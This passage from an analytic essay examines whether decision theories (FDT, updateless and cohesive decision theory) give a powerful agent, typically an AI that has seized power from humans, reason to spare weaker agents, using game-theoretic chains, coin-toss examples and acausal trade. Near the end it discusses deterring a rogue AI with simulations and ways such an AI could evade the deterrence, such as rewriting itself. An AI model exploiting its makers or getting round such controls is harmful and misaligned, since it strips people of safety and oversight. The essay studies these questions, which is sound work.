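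The claim holds as long as every civilisation has behaved, because one that exploits gets 3 + 0 = 3 instead of 2 + 2 = 4. It can fail once a civilisation has misbehaved. Suppose B has exploited A, and C now has B in its power. If C exploits B as a punishment, it gets 3, but D then sees that C exploited the civilisation below it and exploits C, leaving C with 3 + 0 = 3. If C forgives B, it gets 2 and D spares it, for a total of 2 + 2 = 4. B can work out that C will do better by forgiving, so it exploits A, C forgives it, and B finishes with 3 + 2 = 5.

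The threat to punish is therefore not credible, and the rule isn't subgame-perfect. Being updateless doesn't give C a reason to adopt the rule either. An agent sometimes benefits from carrying out a costly threat because its reputation for doing so deters others from harming it. Here the threat protects A, and C gains nothing from A's safety. If C's policy of punishing always deterred B, C would get 4 points, the same as it gets by forgiving, and it would get 3 whenever deterrence failed.

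Biologists faced the same problem in explaining why people help strangers who will never repay them. An early proposal was image scoring, in which individuals help those who have helped others and refuse those who haven't. It did well in simulations of small groups, but Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, point to analytical arguments that using it is not in an individual's own interest. Someone who refuses to help an unhelpful person looks unhelpful too, and so risks being refused help later.

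The usual repair is to judge agents by their standing. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by exploiting somebody who is in good standing. Exploiting someone in bad standing is excused. The rule then tells each civilisation to spare those in good standing and exploit the rest. C's options after B has exploited A now look different:

| | D judges acts alone | D judges standing |
|---|---|---|
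| **C punishes B** | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| **C forgives B** | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

C punishes B for exploiting A, so B prefers to spare A and get 4 points rather than exploit it and get 3. An agent that faces a civilisation in good standing gets 2 + 2*m* by sparing it and 3 by exploiting it. If the civilisation is in bad standing, the agent gets 2 + 2*m* by sparing it and 3 + 2*m* by exploiting it. As long as *m* stays above one half, no agent gains by breaking the rule after any history, so the claim of subgame perfection is true of this version.

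Standing also copes better with accidents. Suppose B means to spare A but destroys it by mistake. If everyone follows the rule and judges acts alone, C exploits B, D exploits C for exploiting B, E exploits D, and so on without end. Under standing, the exploitation stops with B. Panchanathan and Boyd similarly find in *A tale of two defectors* that image scoring can't support indirect reciprocity once errors are allowed, whereas standing is evolutionarily stable. They add that standing requires more information than other people's actions alone.

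That extra information may be very hard to get in a chain of civilisations. D has to know what C did to B and whether B deserved it, which depends on what B did to A and whether A deserved *that*. The victims, the obvious witnesses, may no longer exist. C also has a motive to lie, because it gets 5 points if B is in bad standing and only 4 if B is in good standing. Excusing the exploitation of wrongdoers therefore gives strong agents a reason to look for wrongdoing in weaker agents and to convince others of it.

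### How much of the past must a judge see?

Economists have studied a problem with almost the same structure. In Paul Samuelson's model of overlapping generations, the young can give something up to support the old, who can never repay them. The young do so hoping that the next generation will support them in turn. In *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (1998), V. Bhaskar found that even mild limits on what people know of the past prevent such transfers in any equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

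Suppose each civilisation in the chain can see only the last two acts. D sees what C did to B and what B did to A. C saw how A treated the civilisation below it, but D did not. D can't react to an act it doesn't know about, so C gains nothing by considering A's conduct when deciding how to treat B, and ignores it. Every other civilisation ignores the older of the two acts it sees for the same reason, so each responds only to the latest one. But if D reacts only to what C did to B, C also gains nothing by considering how B treated A. C therefore ignores that too, and B can exploit A without consequence.

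The same reasoning applies to a memory of three acts, or three hundred, eliminating one act at a time. It fails only if the whole record is preserved, or if each judge can rely on a summary of everyone's standing kept by someone else.

Bhaskar found that transfers can continue even when people have very little information, if they are exactly indifferent between giving and not giving and randomise with the right probabilities. But small random differences in what people want destroy these equilibria, leaving only the outcome with no transfers. Yoon's *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability* (2001) likewise showed that for certain classes of games, cooperation fails if newcomers see only recent history.

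These results come from simple models of human generations, and a superintelligence might reconstruct the past much better than a pension scheme can. The alliance proposal predicts that members will need excellent investigators and cryptographic ways for agents to prove their good conduct. A strong enough judge might also read an agent's decision procedure directly and not need its history. Still, the results count against the idea that a vague reputation for kindness would be enough, because a judge that knows only that B exploited A can't tell whether B was enforcing the rules or preying on A.

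Universal exploitation is also an equilibrium, because if everyone above you will exploit you regardless, sparing the weak only loses you a point. The payoff model's author expects agents to settle on the better equilibrium once enough of them have switched, so that those who switch early come out ahead, but he doesn't show how the first ones would survive. An agent that spares the weak in a universe of exploiters gets 2 points instead of 3, and it may have only one chance to learn how the civilisation above it behaves.

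### Sparing without being watched

A CDT agent can use the whole argument from standing, because it expects its conduct to cause a later reward or punishment and behaves accordingly. FDT adds something when no one is watching.

Suppose that B, C, D and the rest all share a decision function. None of them can see what the others did, and none will punish anybody. A CDT agent exploits, because nothing it does to the weaker civilisation will influence the stronger one. An FDT agent in the middle of the chain considers the two possible outputs of the function:

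- if the output is "spare", it spares the civilisation below it and the one above spares it, for a total of 2 + 2 = 4;
- if the output is "exploit", it exploits and then suffers the same treatment, for a total of 3 + 0 = 3.

An agent that follows functional decision theory spares the weaker agent. It cannot get the payoff of 5 in the earlier table, just as a player facing its exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma cannot get the 3. Nobody needs a record of the past or has to decide whether a punishment was justified. Agents that share a function also don't have to choose between equilibria, because they can't end up following different rules.

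*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a cleaner example, called the donation ladder. A long list of people receive the same letter. Each can either take $2 or give $5 to the next person down. They care only about their own bank balances, know that they reason in similar ways, and don't know their own positions. Participants can't affect anyone further up the list, so a causal reasoner would have no reason to donate even if the game were repeated many times. But someone who donates can infer that the person above has probably donated too, and so expects to receive $5 instead of the $2 they could have taken.

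Oesterheld applies this to a civilisation that meets a much more primitive one for the first time. The stronger civilisation's advisers point out that the other's defences are laughably weak and recommend destroying it for its resources. He thinks their leader has good reason to refuse if civilisations' decisions are correlated strongly enough. The weaker civilisation can't reward this restraint, but the agents whose decisions correlate with the leader's don't have to be the ones who benefit from it.

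Let *s* be the chance that the agent will meet a stronger one whose choice varies with its own. Any other stronger agent would treat it the same way whether it spares or exploits, so those encounters again drop out of the comparison. Sparing is then worth 2 + 2*s* and exploiting 3, so *s* must exceed one half. This is the same threshold as for *m*, with dependence in place of observation. Oesterheld derives a similar condition in evidential terms. If each agent is 80 per cent likely to do what the other does, one agent's kindness raises the probability of the other's from 20 to 80 per cent. That difference of 0.6 would be just above the threshold here, but an FDT agent would count only the part of it that came from subjunctive dependence.

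The weak point is again *s*. If Wei Dai is right about how little logical correlation there is between humans, *s* is probably close to zero for civilisations that arose separately, in which case the FDT agent exploits weaker agents. It would be higher if very different minds came to reason the same way about this one question. A very simple argument might occur to nearly every advanced mind, and the chain argument is fairly simple. But the argument for exploiting is also simple, and an agent that finds both has no obvious way to tell which will persuade the stronger agent above it.

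### Unravelling from the top

No one will ever have power over the strongest member of a finite chain. If that member knows its rank, it exploits, because it gets 3 points by exploiting and only 2 by sparing. The second strongest, if it also knows its rank, can predict this. It will get nothing from the strongest whatever it does, so it exploits too. The third strongest predicts the second's choice and does the same, and so on down to the bottom. Oesterheld reaches the same result for a ladder of people who know their positions. No. 1 keeps the $2, so No. 2 has no one to receive from and keeps the $2 as well, which leaves No. 3 in the same position.

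Shared decision functions don't prevent this on their own, because "What should I do as No. 1?" and "What should I do as No. 2?" are different questions. The strongest agent might still spare weaker ones if it were updateless and had adopted a policy of doing so before learning its rank. If it isn't updateless, the weaker agents are protected only if some agent is uncertain of its rank.

Not knowing its rank can give a civilisation reason to spare a weaker one. Suppose ten civilisations share a decision function, and each meets only its neighbours in rank. One of them has just met a weaker civilisation. All it knows about its rank is that it isn't last, so it could hold any of the top nine places. In eight of these it has a stronger neighbour, so sparing is worth 2 + 2 × 8/9, or about 3.78, against 3 for exploiting.

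If the strongest civilisation discovers its rank and exploits, the unravelling goes no further unless others can discover their ranks too. A civilisation that knows only that it is neither first nor last has a one in eight chance of being directly below the exploiter, and sparing is still worth 3.75. Even if the top six knew their ranks and all exploited, the seventh, eighth and ninth, unable to tell which of these they were, would average 3.33 by sparing. But the result depends heavily on who can reach whom. If the strongest can exploit everyone below it, no one has anything to gain by sparing the weak.

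Oesterheld suggests that civilisations might hide partly to preserve this ignorance, since a civilisation that could see all the others would know if it was the strongest. He also suggests people ranked some way below the top might do well not to think about the top. No. 42 keeps the money only because he has thought through what the 41 people above him will do. If he just assumed that No. 41 was in much the same position as himself, and No. 41 assumed the same about No. 40, they could both end up better off. That might work for humans, who often don't follow such arguments to the end, but it is hard to imagine a superintelligence failing to notice this one.

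Agents are usually only partly ignorant of their rank, which can weaken the case for sparing the weaker even when no agent is certain of being the strongest. In Alexander's story, Older Brother describes two star systems a thousand light years apart, with civilisations at about the same stage. A superintelligence that arises in one can't know whether the other has already produced one. If each has an even chance of being the stronger, then with the payoffs used here a shared policy of sparing is worth 2 and one of exploiting is worth ½ × 3, or 1.5. But an AI that thought itself 70 per cent likely to be the stronger would expect 0.7 × 3, or 2.1, from exploiting.

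A commenter, Eponymous, pointed out that an AI born early in the universe's history would have this confidence. It would therefore hold out for better terms, and the bargain would have to give older AIs a larger share. As AIs became better at estimating their rank and less averse to risk, the younger AIs' share would shrink towards nothing.

Alexander has since suggested that the terms might move the other way. In *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay published on April Fools' Day 2018, he describes superintelligences that pool their values. They could weight each one's values in proportion to its power, or they might give the weaker ones more weight than that, so as to do better if they turn out to be weak themselves. This would be reasonable to want before learning one's own strength. The two predictions differ mainly because Eponymous's AIs already have a good idea of theirs.

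### Do stronger agents exist?

All of this would matter little to an agent with no stronger agents to worry about, but the alliance's proponent argues that no agent could be confident that it was in that position. Our universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so a newly built AI that assumed it was the strongest would be betting that nobody had a head start and that nobody who started later would ever overtake it. Meeting one stronger hostile AI would be enough for it to lose everything. The author adds a statistical argument that an observer who knows nothing special about itself should reason as if it had been picked at random from all observers, and a random pick probably falls somewhere in the middle.

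A critic replied with a fable in which lions that spare gazelles for fear of dragons go hungry, while lions that look around, see no dragons and eat well have more cubs. The last gazelle gets little comfort from the thought that a dragon may some day avenge it. Simulations of competing populations can help test whether exploiters really would outbreed the cautious. The fable's more immediate point is that a lion has evidence about where it stands among animals, because it has met many gazelles and no dragons. An AI that had spread across a galaxy and found only microbes and ruins would have similar evidence.

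Finding no trace of stronger agents should reassure the agent more if such agents would be easy to detect. Suppose it starts out 90 per cent sure that a stronger agent is within reach, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an agent would have left visible traces by now. After finding none, it should still be 82 per cent sure. If the chance of traces were 95 per cent, it should be only 31 per cent sure, which is too low for sparing weaker agents to be the better choice under the original payoffs.

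And if strong agents conceal themselves completely, as in Alexander's story, it learns nothing from finding none, and it stays at 90 per cent. The problem with this last reply is that no observation of an empty universe could then count against the argument. Our own survival is also weak evidence. It fits a universe whose strongest inhabitants spare species like ours, but another of the story's readers noted that it fits equally well a universe with no very old AIs, or one in which the oldest has not reached us yet.

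The alliance's author concedes that some models of the universe would justify ignoring the whole argument. Life might be extremely rare, and cosmic expansion puts most galaxies permanently out of reach of anything slower than light, so an AI could be the only one that will ever exist in its region. One critic thought rarity might strengthen the case, because an AI that meets few weaker civilisations gives up very little by sparing them. Rarity does reduce the total sacrifice, but it also reduces the chance of meeting anything stronger. An AI deciding about one weak species has to weigh what it would lose by sparing that species against the same reduced *m*.

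Even if there is a dragon, it must also care how the lion treated gazelles. The proponent expects most strong agents to care, because an alliance open to everyone has more potential members than any other. But potential members may not join. Critics answered that alliances take resources to form and maintain, and that some powerful agents would lose more by including humanity than they could gain from its membership. Those agents might form a narrower alliance, open only to the strong. A lion that expected to meet them would do better to spend its time becoming strong enough to join.

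## Should an agent that knows it is strong keep a policy it would have chosen earlier?

An agent that might later meet something stronger can treat the weak well as a precaution. An agent that knows it will never meet anything stronger doesn't have that reason. Suppose A and B know that a fair coin will make one of them permanently strong and the other permanently weak, and that nobody else will ever arrive. If the strong one spares the weak one, each gets a payoff of 2. If it exploits the weak one, it gets 3 and the weak one gets 0. Each cares only about its own payoff.

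Suppose also that A and B follow the same decision procedure, so whichever becomes strong will do the same thing. Before the toss, a shared policy of sparing the weaker agent is worth 2 to each of them and a shared policy of exploiting it is worth 1.5, so both prefer sparing, as with the two star systems in Alexander's story. Then the coin comes up heads and A is strong. A now gets 2 if it spares B and 3 if it exploits B, and nothing B does can change these payoffs.

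Taking the 2 looks imprudent. A is like a homeowner asked on 31 December to pay for fire insurance for the year just ending. The insurance was worth buying in January, but the homeowner now knows they won't need to claim. CDT and EDT agents both exploit, because 3 is more than 2.

The example assumes that B's policy varies with A's. If the chance of that were one half or less, A would have no reason to prefer sparing even before the toss, as in the chain of stronger agents. Treating it as certain leaves only the question of how A should respond to learning that it has won.

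### Paying after losing the toss

Decision theorists usually approach that question through a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and she explains all this and asks you for the $100.

Paying now loses you $100 and gets you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. A is in the same position with smaller numbers. Sparing B loses A 1 point now that A is strong, but a policy of sparing would have gained it 2 points had it been weak. Before A knew which it would be, that policy was therefore worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1, or 0.5 points, more than not sparing, which is the difference between the expected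 scores of 2 and 1.5. B plays the predictor's role, because it would have spared A only if A was going to spare B.

An updateless agent pays the predictor and spares B. An ordinary agent calculates the expected utility of each act given what it has observed. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a page on the Alignment Forum, describes the simplest updateless agent as one that leaves those observations out of the calculation. Such an agent is supposed to behave as if it had already made all the commitments it would have liked to make.

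Such an agent still knows that it is strong. It needs this knowledge to tell which part of its policy applies, since "spare if strong" applies only to the winner, but it doesn't use the knowledge to choose between policies.

### What FDT does with an observation

In the formula for FDT, the observation *x* appears only in the name of the variable that the agent sets. Yudkowsky and Soares point to this as one of two differences from CDT. A CDT agent conditions its beliefs on what it observes. If the observation is *y* instead of *x*, an FDT agent changes the variable it intervenes on from "what my procedure outputs after seeing *x*" to "what my procedure outputs after seeing *y*".

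For A, the variable is "what my procedure outputs on learning that I am strong". It determines what A does if the coin lands heads and what B does if it lands tails. A has not conditioned on heads, so it still assigns each result a probability of one half. Setting the variable to "spare" gives an expected value of 2 and setting it to "exploit" gives 1.5, so A spares B. If A had conditioned on heads first, sparing would have given 2 and exploiting 3, so A would have exploited B.

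Yudkowsky and Soares would have an agent keep such a policy even when it stands to lose far more than 1 point out of 3. In one of their cases, a blackmailer holds a secret whose publication would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent pays her $1,000. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment 0.09 per cent of the time. An agent whose policy is to refuse expects to lose $900, and one whose policy is to pay loses $1,000. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the demand, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. It would pay only if her error rate were above 0.1 per cent.

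However, the two cases differ in whether the agent's policy affects what it observes. Agents who refuse blackmail seldom get the letter, and the hitchhiker's policy likewise affects whether he finds himself in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent should consider that it might have seen something different if it had acted differently. But A would have won the toss whatever its policy was.

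One could therefore write a more moderate rule that conditions on every observation except those that depend on the agent's decision. An agent following that rule would pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer, but it would also exploit B. The dilemmas that Yudkowsky and Soares work through don't distinguish this rule from theirs. Two other things do: their formula, which never conditions on *x*, and their claim that FDT agents always act as they would have precommitted to act.

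The formula also has a gap, which matters more for weaker agents. It treats anything already built into the agent's probability distribution *P* as settled. In Newcomb's problem, for example, *P* already includes the fact that the agent is facing Newcomb's problem. If A's starting beliefs made it certain that it would be the strong one, the formula would give 2 for sparing and 3 for exploiting, and A would exploit. FDT requires an agent to set aside what is in *x* when it compares its options, but it doesn't specify how much of the agent's knowledge belongs in *x*. An AI whose first coherent beliefs included its superiority over its makers could therefore exploit them and still follow the formula exactly.

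### Commitments the agent never made

Before the toss, a CDT agent would sign a binding contract to spare the loser, provided B's signature depended on its own, because the contract is worth 2 and going without is worth 1.5. The theories disagree about what A should do if nobody offered it a contract.

One view is that A has simply been unlucky. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne took this view in 2004 about a case they called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. One more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so taking it always seems better. She takes them all and ends up 9 points worse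 off than if she had refused every piece. If she could bind herself in advance, she would stop after some finite number. The three philosophers conclude that Eve's trouble is her inability to bind herself, not her decision theory.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects that excuse. Giving Eve the power to bind herself gives her extra options and so puts her in a different situation. That she would do well there doesn't make the advice she gets here any better, especially if another rule would keep her in Eden without any binding. He constructs such a rule, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It scores each complete strategy *CS*, meaning a plan that covers every decision the agent might face, as follows:

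$$\mathrm{CoEU}(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i : CS) \cdot iu(w_i)$$

*ic* stands for the agent's initial degrees of belief, *iu* for its initial utilities, and each *wᵢ* is a way the world might be. The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and does what that strategy prescribes for its present situation. In effect, it does what it would have bound itself to do. Meacham's rule requires no plan, foresight or willpower, whereas related rules that David Gauthier and others had proposed rely on the agent having already made a plan or commitment.

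A natural objection is that an agent should do what is reasonable given its current beliefs, and A now believes it has won. Meacham replies that this begs the question. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility given those beliefs, the objection assumes the theory it is meant to support. If "reasonable" means following the cohesive rule, A is already being reasonable.

In the coin toss, the rule's recommendation depends on how A works out the consequences of a strategy. Meacham allows for a causal and an evidential reading. On the causal reading, A exploits B, because A's strategy has no effect on B's, and binding itself to spare B would lose A a point half the time and gain it nothing. On the evidential reading, A spares B, because A's sparing is a sign that B would have spared A too. So the willingness to act on old commitments protects the weak only if somebody else's mercy depends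 on those commitments.

In a footnote, Meacham sketches a rule for coordinating different agents. The rule ranks joint plans, which assign a strategy to every possible agent, and each agent does its part in the best one. If each agent ranks the plans by its own utility, as the formula suggests, A ranks highest the plan in which A exploits and B spares, which is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 2, or 2.5, to A. B ranks the reverse highest. Each then does its part in its own top plan, so whoever wins the toss exploits the other. FDT avoids this only where the two agents' choices vary together, so that neither can expect to exploit while the other spares.

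Meacham doesn't endorse the cohesive rule in the end. He thinks standard decision theory may still be the most plausible overall, and that his rule has odd results of its own. Under the rule, an alcoholic should go to a bar she enjoys because the best complete strategy is to go and not drink, even though she believes she will probably start drinking once she is there.

### Bomb

The best-known attack on this way of reasoning is MacAskill's example Bomb, which Bentham's Bulldog gives in full. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and you can see the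 bomb.

Under FDT, you should take Left. If your procedure outputs "Right", you lose $100 for certain, and if it outputs "Left", you have a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death and otherwise lose nothing. "Right" is the better output only if burning to death is worse for you than losing $10²⁶. Bentham's Bulldog finds this absurd because you already know for certain what will happen, and you know that taking Left will do you no good.

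In his second case, everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor simulates each sleeper to predict whether they would painfully cut off a leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. She is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and wakes only those she expects to do it. You have been awake for thirty years, and waking was very good for you. Under FDT, you should now cut off your leg.

Schwarz gives an example with the same structure but no predictor. In it, he knows that having a child would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT ruled out having children, he might never have been born, so under FDT he should have a child. People in his position who follow CDT don't have children and lead happier lives.

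Defenders of FDT have answered Bomb in two ways. One is that people disposed to take Left benefit from that disposition, because they almost never find a bomb there. The other is that you can't be sure you are the real person and not the predictor's simulation, in which case your choice will determine whether the real person faces a bomb. Bentham's Bulldog finds the second answer bizarre. We can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so you know you are not it. And a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care what happened to the person it was simulating.

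The first answer is stronger, and it extends to the other two cases. If a trillion trillion people face the predictor and all are disposed to take Left, about one burns and the rest save $100 each. Most sleepers who wouldn't cut off a leg never wake. The happier people in Schwarz's case had fathers who didn't reason as they do. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point when they write that "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents," meaning travellers who intend to cheat the driver.

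None of this helps A, because exploiters become strong just as often as sparers:

| Shared policy | Payoff if strong | Payoff if weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spare** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Exploit** | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, almost nobody who faces a full box takes both. Among the winners of the toss, however, exploiters get 3 and sparers get 2. Sparers come out ahead only when the losers are counted too, and A knows that it has won. An agent with a policy of taking Left in Bomb is worse off for it once in 10²⁴ times, whereas an agent with a policy of sparing the weak gets less every time it wins.

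In another way, Bomb is a harder case for FDT than the coin toss. Much of its force comes from its horrific outcome, whereas A only has to accept 2 points instead of 3. The reader must also trust a note announcing an almost impossible mistake, while A needs to believe only that a coin has landed heads. So someone could take Right in Bomb and still think that A should spare B. But the principle behind Bomb, that one shouldn't accept a loss for a benefit one knows will never come, applies fully to A.

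### What the arguments for FDT are worth to the weak

Bentham's Bulldog argues that a disposition can be useful to have even when acting on it is irrational, which would explain all these cases. If a predictor blackmails only people who will pay, it is useful to be someone who won't. But once the letter has arrived, it is rational to pay the $100 to keep your life from being ruined. Similarly, on this view, it was useful to A before the toss to be an agent that spares, but now that A knows it is strong, it is rational for A to exploit.

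Yudkowsky and Soares reject the distinction and give three arguments. One is that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had. Another is that information should never make a rational agent expect to be worse off. Suppose A and B each have to set a switch to "spare" or "exploit", and only the winner's switch works. EDT agents that set their switches before hearing the result choose "spare", since each takes its own choice as evidence of the other's, and each expects 2 points. If they hear the result first, the winner chooses "exploit", so each expects only 1.5 beforehand. Each would therefore give up as much as half a point to keep both of them from finding out who won. An FDT agent would gain nothing by preventing this.

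Yudkowsky and Soares's last argument, which they think gives the others their force, is that FDT agents get more of what they want. Bentham's Bulldog answers that this depends on who sets the problems. A predictor could give a million dollars to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and then CDT agents would be richer. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that unfair, because the reward depends on what an agent would do in some other problem. They claim only that FDT does best when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends solely on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, an FDT agent always loses a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of that agent, and they have no general method for constructing the equivalent game for a CDT agent.

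The coin toss is fair by that informal standard, so FDT does better on average. But Bentham's Bulldog is right that this can't settle the dispute, because the theories differ on which outcomes an agent should average over once it has seen how the coin landed.

He also objects to the way FDT distinguishes between kinds of correlation. Suppose one predictor simulates you and another checks for a gene, and their predictions always match. Under FDT, you should take one box from the first and both boxes from the second. He thinks it is obvious that you should respond to both in the same way. In the coin toss, B might be merciful exactly when A is, either because they run the same procedure or because one designer gave them both the same mild temperament. Under FDT, only the first gives A a reason to spare B. A defender can reply that the predictions match only among agents as they actually are,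 and that if A's procedure had a different output, their shared temperament would stay the same. That reply is consistent, but it relies on the same unexplained counterfactuals as the rest of the theory.

The disagreement may partly be about what a decision theory is for. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who attributes much of academics' lack of interest in these theories to a semantic disagreement about what decision theory is trying to do and what words like "right" mean. The essay reinterprets the theories as being about which commitments to make, which leaves critics with much less to object to. Even Bentham's Bulldog grants that something like FDT may describe the dispositions one would want to have.

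Both sides could then agree on what to build. If someone designing A before the toss wanted A to do well and knew that B would have the same design, they should make A a sparer. The two sides would still disagree about an agent that nobody designed with this in mind and that finds itself already strong. It also matters whether a sparer stays one. A CDT agent that had only resolved to be merciful would drop the resolution once it won. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent holding a blackmail letter has no desire to turn itself into a CDT agent, and the same reasoning would keep A from rewriting itself after the toss. Proving that an agent's properties will last is harder. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory.

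### How far back should the agent go?

So far A has evaluated its policy from just before the toss, but that moment has no special status, and choosing a different one can change the answer. Suppose the coin may be biased, and A has a chance *p* of becoming strong. A shared policy of sparing is still worth 2 to A, and exploiting is worth 3*p*, so sparing is better only if *p* is below two thirds. Now suppose A believes in the morning that the coin is fair, then learns at noon, before the toss, that it is weighted 80 to 20 in A's favour. A should spare B according to its morning beliefs, since exploiting is worth only 1.5, but exploit B according to its noon beliefs, since exploiting is then worth 2.4. If A goes back further, to before it knew anything about coins, the answer could change again.

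Christiano says he is unsure how far back to go in choosing the beliefs by which he evaluates his decisions. He thinks one should obviously commit to something like updateless decision theory from now on, and he has no doubts about using roughly what he believed in 2012. He is much less sure about using his beliefs from 2011, when he was just starting to think about these arguments. He also wonders whether to go back further, to an idealised version of his first coherent beliefs, to a state in which he was mostly ignorant of his own values, or even to one in which he didn't know basic facts of arithmetic.

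Committing from now on is the easiest of these to justify, but it protects weaker agents the least because it covers only questions that are still open when the agent commits. If A first considers the matter after the toss has made it strong, it no longer risks being weak, so it exploits B. Starting from the agent's first beliefs would cover more, but Meacham considers it arbitrary to favour those over its last ones. He prefers the beliefs an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Nobody has worked out what chance of being strong A would assign under those beliefs, and A would exploit B if that chance were above two thirds.

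The case for sparing a weaker agent may depend on the stronger agent's uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose A is strong if the trillionth digit of pi is odd and B is strong if it is even. A human would treat this as a fair coin toss. A machine that can compute the digit may never have been in doubt about it, and could become uncertain only by setting aside some mathematics. A superintelligence's advantage over humans may be more like the digit of pi than a coin toss. If that advantage follows from facts about brains and computers that the machine understood from the start, it could never reasonably have feared being the weaker party.

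Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has suggested going back even further. In the discussion of Soares's essay, he wrote that any hope he had of decision theory leading to a good outcome came mostly from the possibility that a fully developed updateless theory would go "all the way back", to a point where an agent is uncertain which agent it is. He added that he hadn't thought about it much and that the idea might be crazy.

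Choosing a policy as if you didn't know which agent you were is attractive because it would remove the need for a coin toss. Suppose A was always going to be strong and B was always going to be weak. An agent that didn't know whether it was A or B, and thought each equally likely, would value sparing at 2 and exploiting at 1.5, just as A did before the toss. John Rawls used a similar device in political philosophy, asking which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it.

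Another commenter had a similar intuition, and also thought it might be crazy, but pointed out that FDT still ranks results by the agent's own utility, even though it gives the agent's physical act no special importance. The theory treats every act as the output of a function that others may share. Ranking results this way matters if the agent is a paperclip-maximiser, but not if it wants things to go well for itself, whoever it turns out to be. Suppose A cares only about how many paperclips exist, and its payoffs count them. If the strong agent exploits the weak one, 3 paperclips will exist, and if it spares the weak one, 2 will. An agent with A's goal prefers 3 even if it has no idea whether it is A or B. It would care about B's payoff only if it were also unsure what it wants.

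One forum proposal accepts this and lets the earlier, ignorant agent choose the later agent's values along with its policy. Its author observes that people got their values from some process anyway, and that the change would bring updateless decision theory closer to an ethical theory. He ended up more suspicious of consulting an earlier self at all. A would have to give up its current goals because an agent that lacked them would have preferred others. That might be admirable, but A would no longer be sparing B to achieve anything it now wants.

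The commenter who raised the point about utilities saw no reason why a machine would need a compassionate version of the theory to become powerful. The commenter thought any hope in such a theory depended on people working it out and building machines that follow it from the start. Ngo weakly disagreed, because he thought that if the theory does lead to compassion, a machine that was rapidly becoming more coherent might become compassionate by itself. But he conceded that humans were already fairly close to being able to remake the universe without having adopted any such theory, and that this was a strong argument against his view.

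## Can deals across possible worlds, or simulations, pay a strong agent to spare a weak one?

A strong agent that keeps its own goals and ignores any policy it might once have chosen could still spare a weaker agent in exchange for something it wants. The weaker agent has nothing to offer in the world where it lost, but there may be other possible worlds where it won and has plenty of resources. The winners could use some of those resources for whatever the strong agent wants, on condition that it spares the losers. This would be acausal trade between parties in different worlds, and it would not need a third agent stronger than both of them. Nearly everyone who has written about the idea takes the weaker agent to be humans and the stronger one to be an AI that has seized power from them.

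### Deterring an AI with simulations

Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that people could deter a rogue AI before anyone had built it. In his example, the AI's goal is to finish one long computation, and turning Earth into computing hardware would make it slightly more likely to succeed. People would announce that if they ever build a friendly AI, it will simulate rogue AIs like this one. The friendly AI will let a simulated AI finish its computation if that AI spares the humans in its simulation, and will switch it off otherwise.

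Suppose the rogue AI is 99 per cent likely to finish if it takes Earth and 90 per cent likely if it doesn't, and thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. If it takes Earth, the friendly AI will switch it off if it is simulated, so its chance of finishing is 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5 per cent. If it spares Earth, its chance is 90 per cent whether it is real or simulated. One critic objected that the AI could start by rewriting itself so that it couldn't understand such threats, so threatening it would be pointless. Another reader answered that if the friendly AI also switches off AIs that do this, rewriting itself leaves the rogue AI with the same 49.5 per cent chance.

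*Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a blog post, compares the idea of deterring an AI with simulations to a case devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. Dr Evil, safe in his base, learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should surrender, because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate, but Elga is "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. The blogger doubts that Elga would surrender in Dr Evil's place, and lists ways the plan to deter an AI could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, its makers might have built in the assumption that its world is real, or its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation. The blogger thinks the plan would need a lot of luck but might be worth trying, given the stakes.

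In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the same possibility under the name "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it is probably in a simulation may behave the way it thinks the simulators want, even if no simulators exist. Neither version does much to restrain an AI that wants real paperclips. It can't make any inside a simulation, so it loses nothing if someone switches the simulation off.

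### Ten planets for one

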